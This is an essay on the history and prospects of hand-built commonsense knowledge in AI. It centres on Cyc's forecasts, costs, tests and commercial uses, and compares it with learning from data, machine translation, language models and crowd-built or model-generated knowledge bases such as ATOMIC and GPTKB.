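More than a third of the statements came from sources meant to persuade or to sound wise, and raters classed nearly two-thirds as opinions. Lenat's examples about noses and peanut butter are closer to the statements that scored well. The study is more troubling for assertions about manners, work and family life, where Cyc's staff could easily mistake their own views for everyone's.

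Lenat replied that microtheories can hold conflicting beliefs. Lenat and Marcus mention contexts for different cultures, and for what a person or group believes to be true. This answers the charge that Cyc can represent only one outlook, but it does not fully answer Adam. According to Lenat and Marcus, such beliefs are generally false in the broader context, or they would not need a separate one, and somebody still has to decide which beliefs go in the broader context.

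Learning from data does not remove this problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores that 35 language models gave to statements with the scores people gave. The best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores, while the scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other.

### Learning it from data

People who accept that common sense can be written down may still doubt that it is worth decades of work. Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then at Google, argued for learning from data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They noted that machine learning's greatest successes in language had been speech recognition and translation, even though these are harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. They attributed this to the huge number of worked examples that people create by transcribing speech and translating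 documents every day for their own purposes.

Halevy and colleagues also argued that simple methods with a great deal of data beat elaborate methods with less. In one example, a program filled holes in photographs by finding a matching piece in another photograph. It did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions. The researchers also warned that general rules tend to miss rare facts, which make up most of a large collection.

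Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, drew a broader conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and eventually a general method that could use far more computing power overtook their work. He thought search and learning were the two general methods that could keep improving with more computing power.

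Sutton wanted researchers to stop building even simple ideas about space, objects or multiple agents into their systems, because he thought the real contents of minds were hopelessly complicated. His advice rules out most of core knowledge as well as Cyc. Lenat agreed that minds are complicated, and often mocked colleagues for hoping to find a few elegant laws of thought. But he concluded that people should write the complexity down, while Sutton wanted them to build systems that can discover it.

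Sutton generalized the lesson from a handful of cases that he chose, and Brooks disputed it a few days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had built into the convolutional networks behind the success in vision the idea that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. People had also chosen and labelled the training data. Brooks's examples show that successful systems still contain useful priors, but these priors are small and general, and his reply gives no reason to think that a million everyday assertions would have helped.

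Language models are an imperfect example of Sutton's lesson because they learn from what people have written. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were an example of it, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In his view, training on text may turn out to be another way of building in human knowledge.

### The precedent of machine translation

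Translation is the closest precedent for a contest between a hand-built account of meaning and learning from data. One traditional approach was to design an interlingua, a universal language for meanings. A program would convert a Japanese sentence into the interlingua and then into English. Ten languages would need 20 converters, ten into the interlingua and ten out of it, instead of a separate system for each of the 90 combinations of source and target language. CycL could have served as an interlingua, and Lenat hoped that Cyc would support translation.

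In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM tried something different. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and eventually trained their system on about 1.8 million pairs of matching sentences. To translate a French sentence *f*, the system looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

*P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*)

The first factor measures how likely the sentence is as English, and the second measures how likely a translator would be to produce *f* from *e*. The system estimated the first from English text and the second from the paired sentences, without being given the meaning of any word.

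Statistical translation was not clearly better at first. In American government tests in the early 1990s, IBM's system produced more fluent English than Systran, an established program with hand-written rules, but conveyed less of the original meaning. Data and computing power then grew, and Google replaced Systran's software with its own statistical system in 2007. Neural networks began to replace statistical systems in about 2016. The software company ABBYY had worked on an interlingua since the 1990s and spent more than $80 million on it. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it could not compete with Google's system in translation, and it used the technology for other purposes.

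This is strong evidence against Lenat's claim that good translation would require hand-written common sense. It is weaker evidence about common sense in general, for the reason Halevy and colleagues gave. Translators leave behind millions of examples of their work, but nobody routinely writes out the everyday inferences that go with a sentence, so a system that learns common sense from text has to learn it indirectly.

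### How predicting text can teach what no text states

One of Lenat's own examples shows how this can work. He imagined a word processor checking a sentence in which Huck enjoys resting his toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". The last word should obviously be "dock", since the *s* and *d* keys are adjacent. Lenat thought a program would need common sense to see this, because "toes" and "sock" often occur together and simple statistics would favour the mistake.

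That is true of a program that counts which words occur near each other. A language model instead estimates the probability of each possible next word from everything that comes before it. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of a real text, and a procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual word more probable. The training text mentions many wooden docks, floors and spoons, and many woollen socks, but almost no wooden socks. The model can reduce its errors by giving "sock" a very low probability after "warm rough wooden", no matter how often "toes" appears earlier in the sentence.

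The typing error then calls for the same calculation as IBM's translations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model gives "dock" a probability of 1 in 20 and "sock" 1 in a million, and that a typist hits *s* instead of *d* once in a thousand times:

| Intended word | Probability in this sentence | Chance of typing "sock" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| sock | 0.000001 | about 1 | 0.000001 |

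"Dock" comes out 50 times as likely. Nobody had to write that socks are not made of wood, or that people like to rest their feet on a warm dock. The model learns the first fact from what people write about socks and wood, and the second from many separate descriptions of docks, summer and bare feet.

The model can also go beyond the phrases in its training text. "Sock" and "mitten" appear in similar sentences, so training tends to give them similar internal representations, and what the model learns about one carries over to the other. This is a prior that comes from the network's design and earlier learning. It lets the model treat "wooden mitten" as odd even if it has seen few sentences about what mittens are made of.

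Lenat's example therefore does not show that a program needs explicit assertions. But the model may guess one word well and still be unable to answer other questions about docks or explain its choice.

### What people leave out

The sock example depends on inferring something from a phrase's absence. "Wooden socks" is rare in text because wooden socks are rare. But "the cat was breathing" is also rare, because cats breathe all the time and writers seldom mention it. A learner trained only on text has to distinguish between these two reasons for a phrase being rare.

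Lenat and Marcus gave the example that people believe cats can breathe, which text rarely states. They reported that in 2023 ChatGPT answered incorrectly when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes it. A learner could still infer the answer from facts that do appear in text, such as that cats are animals, that animals breathe and that adults know this. One wrong answer from an early model shows only that it did not make such inferences reliably.

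Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) measured reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a trillion-word collection of web text, "murdered" occurred about 2.8 million times, "blinked" about 390,000 times and "exhaled" about 170,000 times. They also counted nearly 19 million mentions of people's heads but only about 17,000 of their gallbladders. A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that about one person in a thousand has a gallbladder.

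More text of the same kind would not correct this, because it would have the same bias. Gordon and Lenhart Schubert had already looked for a way around it in 2011. Writers mention exceptions because they are newsworthy, and an exception reveals the rule it breaks. To find exceptions, Gordon and Schubert used words such as "but" and "yet", which often mark a failed expectation. If someone writes that a chair was covered but got wet, a program can infer that covered chairs normally stay dry.

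Language models might pick up such signals without anyone pointing them out. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested this in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), using models such as BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than raw text counts on common actions that people seldom mention, but they overestimated very rare actions, in some cases more than the counts did.

Colour is a convenient test because people can check it by looking. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues asked people for the typical colours of 521 everyday objects and compared their answers with language models' predictions. The predictions matched the colours mentioned in text better than the colours people reported. Writers often mention a colour only when it is unusual, and call a yellow banana just a "banana". Models also trained on images did better, which suggests that other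 data can supply some of what text leaves out.

In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2023), Carina Kauf, Anna Ivanova and colleagues tested language models on impossible events and on merely unlikely ones. The models nearly always gave possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, rating "the teacher bought the laptop" above "the laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when the implausible event was only unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. We would expect this from reporting bias, because impossible events hardly ever appear in factual text, while unlikely ones appear more often than their real frequency would suggest.

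All these models are much weaker than those of 2026, and many newer systems also learn from images and from people's corrections. The studies show that a bias in the text can pass into a model, but not that it must remain there. They also imply a more limited role for a knowledge base than Lenat intended. It would need to contain only what a machine's other sources leave out or distort, rather than everything the machine must know before it can learn.

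## What forty years of Cyc produced

Lenat expected experience to settle whether machines need hand-written common sense, and he worked on Cyc for almost forty years, until his death in 2023. He made dated forecasts throughout, which can be compared with what happened. The fullest history is Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), which gives totals of 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu is hostile to the project and calls it a failure, but most of these totals fit what Lenat and his company, Cycorp, have published. Lenat titled a 2022 article *Creating a 30-Million-Rule System*, and Cycorp's website gives a figure of more than 25 million. The staff had put in about 100 person-years by 1995. The other 1,900 would average about 70 a year up to 2022, which is plausible for a company of 50 to 200 people.

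Cyc's cost is less certain. Cycorp claims that $100 million went into Cyc in the decade before the company was founded in the mid-1990s, but Liu found a figure of $60 million for all spending up to 2002.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In 1985 Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned to begin with 400 encyclopedia articles, as different as possible. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would add the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles. For each one, they would copy and edit the entry for a similar article, so someone entering Britannia metal could start from pewter. Most articles were one paragraph long, so at a paragraph a day and about 200 working days a year, this came to 150 person-years, not counting the researchers' own work on the first 400.

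In 1985, Cyc's developers had to add dozens of new common-sense concepts for each new article. They expected this to fall to about one concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They also wrote that if they were not close to representing at least one article of every type after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

The staff soon dropped these targets because they decided that what articles leave out mattered more than what they state. Later forecasts were mostly about when Cyc would start learning for itself. In 1990 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha argued that the project might be complete in five years. In 2001 Lenat planned to let volunteers on the internet add knowledge, and expected the total to rise from 1.5 million assertions to 100 million by 2007. By 2016 a new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc to businesses. In MIT Technology Review's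 *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason and said that most of the knowledge left to enter was specialist knowledge.

| Year | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 articles, then about 30,000 by 1993 | By 1987 the staff were mainly recording what articles leave out |
| 1989–90 | Cyc learns mostly by itself by about 1995 | In 1995 people were still entering knowledge by hand |
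| 1995 | High hopes for learning and reading within ten years | In 2006 about half of one system's translations into CycL were correct |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 15 million in 2017 |
| 2016 | Cyc's general knowledge is largely done | In 2023 people still checked every new assertion |

Lenat was roughly right about how long it would take to write the assertions. He reported that by 1995 Cyc had about a million, the number his group had estimated in 1984. But Cyc did not start learning by itself then, and the target had already risen. *Scientific American* reported in 1991 that Lenat expected the turning point, when Cyc would start learning by itself, at about 10 million. By 2001 he put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million. In 2015 he said that Cyc was 95% of the way to the turning point with 15 million assertions, which would put the turning point at just under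 16 million, a number Cyc has since passed.

### Eight minutes per assertion

Lenat estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes to write, including the time spent working out what people know and testing the result. The totals imply far less. With 2,000 working hours in a year,

2,000 person-years × 2,000 hours × 60 minutes / 30,000,000 assertions = 8 minutes per assertion

This counts everyone's time, including that of programmers and people working for clients. At 80 minutes each, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years.

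The most likely explanation is that most of Cyc's assertions are much simpler than the rules Lenat had in mind. In 1995 Lenat mentioned a thousand assertions of the form "masons are builders", each of which a person can enter in seconds. Intelligence specialists with a little training later entered up to 100 assertions an hour about terrorist groups. Cycorp also has tools that import whole collections of statements from other sources.

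As a rough estimate, if simple facts took 36 seconds each and rules took 80 minutes, an average of 8 minutes per assertion would mean that about 9% of the assertions, or 2.8 million, were rules. The real number is probably lower, since the staff spent much of their time on other work. Recent imports cannot fully explain the low average, because by 1995 100 person-years of work had produced a million assertions, an average of only 12 minutes each.

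The total is therefore a poor measure of how much common sense Cyc has. In a 2015 review of commonsense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained that outsiders could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialized subjects such as medical records or terrorism.

Liu also estimates that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Lenat's theory predicts a fall, because a system that knows more should be able to learn more cheaply. But the cost would also have fallen if the staff had moved from working out common sense to copying business rules that clients had already written down. The estimates are also rough, since dividing Cyc's total cost of $200 million by its 30 million assertions gives almost $7 per assertion, more than either estimate.

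### Tests against other systems

Cyc took part in few public tests, two of which were DARPA research programmes. The first, High Performance Knowledge Bases, began in 1997 and involved more than 15 contractors. It was meant to let developers assemble new systems from a library of reusable knowledge, although Cohen, Schrag and colleagues (1998), in *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project*, warned that this was not immediately achievable. The contractors worked on two main problems, managing international crises and reasoning about battlefields. Kingston, in *High Performance Knowledge Bases*, describes one exercise in which four organisations built systems to plan military workarounds, such as how to get past a destroyed bridge.

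These exercises are weak evidence about common sense. Contractors often combined their components, and the problems required a great deal of military knowledge that somebody had to enter first, so a good score would not show how much Cyc's everyday knowledge had contributed.

DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, aimed to reduce the effort of entering knowledge. Cycorp built a system called KRAKEN for it, so that experts in other subjects could add to Cyc without learning logic. Five other organisations were subcontractors, and KRAKEN went through three annual evaluations.

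Project Halo allowed a more direct comparison. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer scientific questions and explain its answers. In 2002 it began a six-month trial with teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Each team encoded part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an American exam that can earn school pupils university credit. The systems then answered unseen questions. Experts marked the answers by the exam board's rules, according to Angele and colleagues, who built Ontoprise's system.

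The three systems got between 30% and 50% of the questions right, which the organisers considered comparable to the median human score. This showed that programs could use textbook knowledge in logical form to answer new questions. Cycorp was the only team that started with more than a million everyday assertions, but the results showed no obvious benefit from them.

Common sense may not help much in a chemistry exam, which mostly requires applying formulas and rules about reactions. But Lenat had also argued that a system with broad knowledge would acquire specialist knowledge faster. All three teams had the same six months, so the trial was also a small test of that claim, and the results do not support it.

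It was also expensive. Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* reports that the teams encoded 70 pages of material at about $10,000 a page, and that their engineers did not know enough chemistry to structure the material well. Vulcan's contractors later cut the cost to $100 a page. In an experiment that ended in 2006, their software answered about 40% of exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics.

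From the 1990s onwards, Lenat's favourite way to show that understanding language takes common sense was to compare sentences that differ by one word. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Researchers later turned pairs like this into a standard test, the Winograd schema challenge. Liu searched nearly everything Cycorp had published and found no score for Cyc on the challenge.

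### What clients used it for

In 1995 Lenat described several working prototypes. One checked personnel databases for entries that break common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Two years earlier, he and Guha had written that Cyc's best short-term uses were fairly mundane, such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to databases. Cycorp's later contracts were mostly of this kind.

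The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government between 2004 and 2008, had more than 200,000 assertions about over 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, and Cyc suggested pieces of CycL that might match it. The analyst picked the right pieces, and Cyc combined them into a query. The inference engine then returned answers with the reasoning behind each one.

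In 2003, *U.S. News & World Report* credited Cyc with having predicted, six months before it happened, that someone might send anthrax through the mail. The same article mentioned another Cyc scenario, in which al-Qaeda attacked the Hoover Dam with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. The anthrax prediction is hard to judge without knowing how many other scenarios Cyc produced and how likely it considered each one.

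The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, began using Cyc in 2007 to help researchers find patients for studies of heart surgery. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a "pericardial window", an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. As in the terrorism system, the user chose among Cyc's interpretations of the question. Cyc then searched the clinic's records and showed why each patient matched the question.

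Lenat said in a 2019 talk that this project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. These figures are the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was reusable, which was the main reason for building it.

The 95% could, however, consist largely of very general assertions, such as that an operation is an event and that events happen at a time. Cyc would use these constantly, but the builders of an ordinary database system could supply them in an afternoon. To find out what the existing knowledge was worth, someone would have to build the same service without it and compare the cost and the answers. Cyc was also only part of the clinic's system. By 2012 the data was in a separate store of 120 million triples, a format Lenat considered too limited for common sense.

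Banks used Cyc to look for insider trading. MIT Technology Review describes a case in which a company's organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc inferred that they knew each other and marked their trades as suspicious. This is a good example of common sense, since a company would be unlikely to record that office neighbours know each other. But a programmer who thought of this rule could have added it to any fraud-detection program.

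At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a speaker for Cycorp called the firm "the last surviving large expert system company". That is a fair description of its business, though Lenat started Cyc to get beyond expert systems.

### Turning English into CycL

To learn by reading, Cyc had to translate English into CycL. Translating CycL into English is easier, because each CycL term has one meaning and a program can fill in templates. Cyc could translate in that direction fairly well by about 2000.

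Cyc had several ways of reading English, from fast and crude to slow and careful. The fastest looked for keywords. Another matched templates such as "A was involved in kidnapping B", which identified A as the kidnapper and B as the victim. Templates could also handle some figures of speech, such as "the heart of Baghdad" for the city's downtown. The slowest method worked out the grammar of the whole sentence and assembled its meaning from the parts.

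In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc could analyse the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. When it had all the proper names, it could also translate most of those sentences into CycL about as well as the staff. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) described a system that found statements, translated them into CycL and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged about 50% of the system's CycL sentences correct.

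One figure measures grammar and the other finished assertions, so they do not show that Cyc got worse. But 50% is far too low for a system that learns by itself. If Cyc had added those assertions automatically, half of them would have been false, and the false ones would have affected how it read later text. A person had to check each assertion, so Cyc could not learn faster than its staff could review.

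Cycorp's products avoided the problem of understanding English by limiting what users could write. Analysts and doctors picked from lists of interpretations. In MathCraft, a game in which schoolchildren teach arithmetic to a computer character, pupils choose from options that Cyc has generated. These designs are sensible, but they rely on users to understand English, which Lenat had expected Cyc to do itself.

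By 2023, Lenat and Marcus accepted that language models were often better than Cyc at understanding English. They hoped the models would do the translation that Cyc's common sense was supposed to make possible.

### Money and secrecy

Lenat began Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had set up because they feared Japan's "fifth generation" AI project. MCC gave him about ten years of steady funding. As it wound down, he moved the project into a new company, Cycorp, which had to find clients. Wood (2005), in *The Cost of Common Sense*, reported that Cycorp had 54 employees and valued its services mainly as a way to fund the research.

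About half of Cycorp's revenue then came from US government agencies. In 2003 Cycorp received $9.8 million from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon surveillance programme, for work that included a prototype database. Other clients included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). Contracts kept the company profitable and debt-free, but Lenat told Wood that "we have had to tack with the funding winds". He thought perhaps half the money moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

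Contracts also made the work harder for outsiders to see. Davis and Marcus wrote that Cyc's team had published astonishingly little in its first 15 years, and not much more after that. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately without publishing the results. Most of the published papers described new ways to get knowledge into Cyc, and few described what it could do with that knowledge.

Cycorp released parts of the system. OpenCyc, a free subset, came out in the early 2000s, and a larger version called ResearchCyc was available to academics. Neither attracted many users. ResearchCyc was hard to use, partly because its hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places. A 2010 usability study found that even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to decide which microtheory a statement belonged in.

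Cycorp released the last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, saying that people had confused this fragment of Cyc with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended about two years later. Between 2014 and 2016, Cycorp also removed most of its public tutorials and documentation, around the time it turned to commercial clients.

On an online forum, former employees have described a friendly, intellectual company that had solved hard problems in large-scale inference. But one also recalled finding whole systems that duplicated each other, written 20 years apart, with no sign of which still worked. Another said programmers often wrote special code the night before a demonstration to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc had inferred from general principles. These accounts are anonymous and unverified. If they are accurate, even Lenat may not have known how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge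 contributed to its answers.

### Failure, success or neither

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI" in 2015. Davis, who is much more sympathetic to symbolic methods, considered the wording harsh but wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers more or less agreed, including many who work on representing knowledge. He suggested that Cycorp should choose any task it liked and show that Cyc was clearly good at it. IBM had done this with Watson, a program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

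Others judge Cyc by what researchers learned from it. Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades, told Marcus that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods "can scale to capture significant portions of commonsense". Guha, who later became a senior engineer at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways of representing context and reasoning at scale, have affected most people's lives. Marcus considered Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He thought it addressed the right problem but that someone would have to find a different way to solve it.

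All of these people except Domingos had worked on Cyc, used it or supported its general approach, so their praise is not independent. But the two groups disagree less than they seem to. Forbus and Guha consider whether people can write down a large amount of common sense in logic, and Cyc shows that they can. Domingos judges Cyc by Lenat's own goal of a machine that educates itself, which Cyc did not reach.

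### Why Cyc never took off

For much of the project's history, Lenat argued that Cyc needed more knowledge. Individual mistakes made this seem plausible. In its early years, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it was melted. The staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but not that a statue must keep its shape. They could correct the mistake by adding one assertion.

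But the same is true of almost any mistake, so the explanation is hard to test. Cyc has 30 million assertions, more than the million of 1984 or the 16 million implied by Lenat's 2015 estimate. Too many of them may be names, business rules and other specialized facts, as a defender could argue, but that leaves no way to tell how much common sense would be enough. The 1985 plan had a better measure, the number of new common-sense concepts that each new article required. If that number had kept falling, it would have been good evidence that the work was nearly finished.

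Cyc's record supports only a weaker criticism than that of Dreyfus and others, who would blame the formalism on the grounds that logical statements cannot capture common sense at all. CycL was expressive enough for the clinic, the banks and the intelligence analysts, but Cyc could draw conclusions quickly only with special-purpose reasoners, which people also had to write. Lenat's early estimates counted facts and rules but left out most of this work.

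The best-documented obstacle is language. Cyc could not learn from books if half of its translations were wrong. But Lenat's theory was that reading was hard for machines because they lacked common sense, so a system with Cyc's knowledge should have read far better. Either Cyc had much less common sense than its size suggests, or common sense helps with reading less than Lenat thought. The success of language models at the same task favours the second explanation, at least for common sense written as assertions by hand.

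Cyc's isolation made these problems harder to notice. A team that competes on public tests learns every year or two whether its method is falling behind. Cycorp mostly answered to clients, who wanted their own systems to work and had little reason to ask which parts of Cyc were responsible. Isolation cannot be the whole explanation, since Cyc had no obvious advantage in Project Halo either, but it is the main reason nobody outside the company can tell which of the other explanations is right.

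### Cycorp in 2026

Cycorp is still in business in Austin, Texas, and now calls its product "Machine Reasoning AI". It sells software for hospital operations and supply chains, and a "knowledge layer" that connects a company's information. Outside developers can build on the platform. Cyc can query a client's databases where they are, so the client does not have to copy everything into one place first.

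Cycorp advertises more than 25 million assertions, the same figure it gave in 2021, along with 1.5 million concepts and 40,000 relations. It promises that Cyc can reason about changing data "just like your best employee". Liu wrote to ask Cycorp how large the knowledge base is now and whether it had tried Cyc on any public benchmarks, but received no reply.

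## Other ways to build a commonsense knowledge base

Cyc's assertions came mainly from a small staff of trained ontologists, who wrote in a language that few other people knew. If this was what limited Cyc, a project that didn't need ontologists should have got further. Since 2000, researchers have tried collecting commonsense knowledge from volunteers, web text, paid crowd workers and language models. These methods produced statements far more cheaply than Cycorp did, but in simpler forms and usually with less checking.

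### Volunteers

The Open Mind Common Sense website opened in 2000 and asked the public for everyday facts. Singh (2002) argued in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* that every ordinary person already has the knowledge AI researchers want, and that researchers could reach millions of these people through the web. One of the site's roughly 25 activities showed visitors two sentences, "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor", and asked for background knowledge. Visitors wrote that Bob was feeling sick, that people with colds sneeze, and that a stethoscope is a piece of medical equipment. By 2002 about 8,000 people had entered 400,000 statements, and the total later passed 700,000.

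Singh considered using CycL but could not expect casual visitors to learn it, so he had them write in plain English. He hoped that programs could also reason in English, without translating it into logic first. He demonstrated this with a search engine that turned "my cat is sick" into a search for "call a veterinarian". One of its eight hand-written rules replaced a word with a more general one, so from "my cat is sick" and "a cat is a kind of pet" it derived "my pet is sick". But the same substitution turns "every cat purrs" into "every pet purrs", which is false because goldfish don't purr. Logic avoids this mistake because its quantifiers distinguish a statement about one cat from a statement about all cats.

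The volunteers' contributions were also uneven. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) reports an early evaluation in which about 47% of the statements were classed as general knowledge, such as "dew is wet", 16% as specific facts, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa", and more than a third as neither.

Researchers then wrote software that converted many of the sentences into a knowledge graph called ConceptNet. A typical triple is "take a nap, causes, have energy". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a later version that also draws on expert-made resources and on games that collect knowledge from their players. Chaudhri and colleagues consider ConceptNet's triples awkward or too limited for general-purpose knowledge. They also point out that "contains" has different meanings in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". The two statements would look alike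 as triples, even though a person can pour the wine out of the bottle but not the alcohol out of the wine.

### Reading the web

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, gathered knowledge from web pages rather than from volunteers. Tom Mitchell, who had argued in 1980 that learners need biases, started it at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. His team gave the program a list of categories and relations with about a dozen examples of each. NELL searched the web for phrases that often appeared near the examples, such as "mayor of" before the names of cities, used those phrases to find more examples, and repeated the process continuously.

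Andrew Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues reported later that year that NELL had collected about 242,000 statements in 67 days, and estimated that 74% were correct. Estimated accuracy fell from about 90% in the first third of the run to 57% in the last. NELL learned from its own output, so one mistake led to others. For example, it classified internet cookies as baked goods and then, because people delete both cookies and files, classified computer files as baked goods too.

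Other programs gathered far more knowledge. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes ASER, a graph of 194 million everyday events and 64 million relations between them, which software extracted from 11 billion words and word fragments. However much text such software processes, it can extract only what people write down, and people write more about murders than about blinking, even though blinking is far more common.

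### Paid crowds

To build *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) paid people to write down what texts leave out. They collected about 24,000 common events from stories, books and other sources, and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Up to three workers then answered questions about each event's causes and effects, giving as many as four answers each. This produced 877,000 triples with nine relations. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of the answers valid.

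Here are some of the answers for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment":

| Relation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why PersonX does it | To be nice |
| How PersonY feels | Flattered |
| What PersonY does as a result | Smiles |
| What PersonY wants to do next | Compliment PersonX back |
| What PersonX is like | Caring |

The answer "smiles" approximates a rule from Cyc's argument about the parent watching a child's first step: when something makes you happy, you smile. In CycL's format, with made-up names for the relations, the rule could look like this:

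`(implies (makesHappy ?EVENT ?PERSON)`
`         (smilesDuring ?PERSON ?EVENT))`

To infer from this rule that PersonY smiles after a compliment, Cyc would need a second rule, that a compliment makes its recipient happy. The ontologist's extra work is worthwhile because the rule about smiling also applies to first steps, presents and good exam results. ATOMIC needs a separate triple for each of these events. However, its workers needed no training, and they recorded several likely consequences that an ontologist might not have thought of.

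ATOMIC's format also has no way to mark alternatives. For example, it can store both brewing coffee and buying coffee as things PersonX needed to do before drinking it, but not the fact that one is usually enough. Chaining triples into a long argument is also difficult, because the end of one triple has to match the start of the next. Only about 47,000 of ATOMIC's 310,000 phrases appear more than once, so an exact match cannot connect the other 85% to a second triple.

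### Language models as authors

In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on ATOMIC and ConceptNet to write new triples. They took OpenAI's first GPT model, which had already learned from a large collection of text, and trained it to produce the last part of a triple from the first two. People judged 77.5% of its first-choice answers correct for ATOMIC events and 91.7% for ConceptNet. When the model gave ten answers to each ATOMIC question, the figure fell to 56%.

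Much of what the model generated came from its pretraining on text. The only ConceptNet triple about mangoes in its training set was that they are used for salsa, but the model generated the statement that a mango is a fruit. A copy without pretraining generated the statement that a mango is a spice. The pretrained model also produced coherent new triples after training on only a tenth of the ATOMIC training data. Lenat planned to use hand-written knowledge to enable a machine to read, but this model learned from text first, and the hand-written triples mostly showed it what kind of statement to produce. It still made mistakes, such as locating dust in a fridge and a finger at "your finger".

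Two years later, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, had GPT-3 write a whole knowledge base. They gave it ten sample events at a time, drawn from 100 they had selected, and it wrote 165,000 new ones. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences per event for each of seven ATOMIC relations. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples.

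Raters accepted a smaller share of GPT-3's triples than of triples written by people. West and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on 10,000 of GPT-3's triples and trained a second model to predict which people would reject. This model learned to remove clumsy phrases and contradictions, such as inferring that someone who cannot find his shirt is wearing a shirt. The last column below shows the size of each collection multiplied by its acceptance rate.

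| Source of the triples | Number | Accepted | Acceptable triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (later version of ATOMIC, same relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-3, lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| GPT-3, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

The strictest filter gave the highest accuracy but discarded more than half of the acceptable triples. West and colleagues worried that it might keep only safe, repetitive statements, but the share of clearly distinct triples rose from 68% to 80%. The raters judged only whether a triple was acceptable, and all seven relations concern the causes and effects of events involving people. The results therefore do not show that GPT-3 could have generated equally good triples about physical objects or time.

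### Extracting everything a model knows

Since 2024, researchers have tried to turn a language model's entire factual knowledge into a knowledge base. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method behind the best-known series, GPTKB. A program prompts a language model for triples about one starting subject, then prompts it about each name in the answers, and repeats the process. The first run, which started with the engineer Vannevar Bush, extracted 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours, for $3,500.

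GPTKB produced nearly 300 triples for each cent spent. West and colleagues put the cost of GPT-3's triples at about a tenth of a cent each and human-written ones at about six cents, while Cyc's total cost works out at almost $7 per assertion. These unit costs are not directly comparable, since one Cyc rule can replace millions of triples. GPTKB's method also favours encyclopedic facts. The program moves from one named entity to another, so it can get from Vannevar Bush to a university, but nothing leads it to facts about what happens when a table is cut in half.

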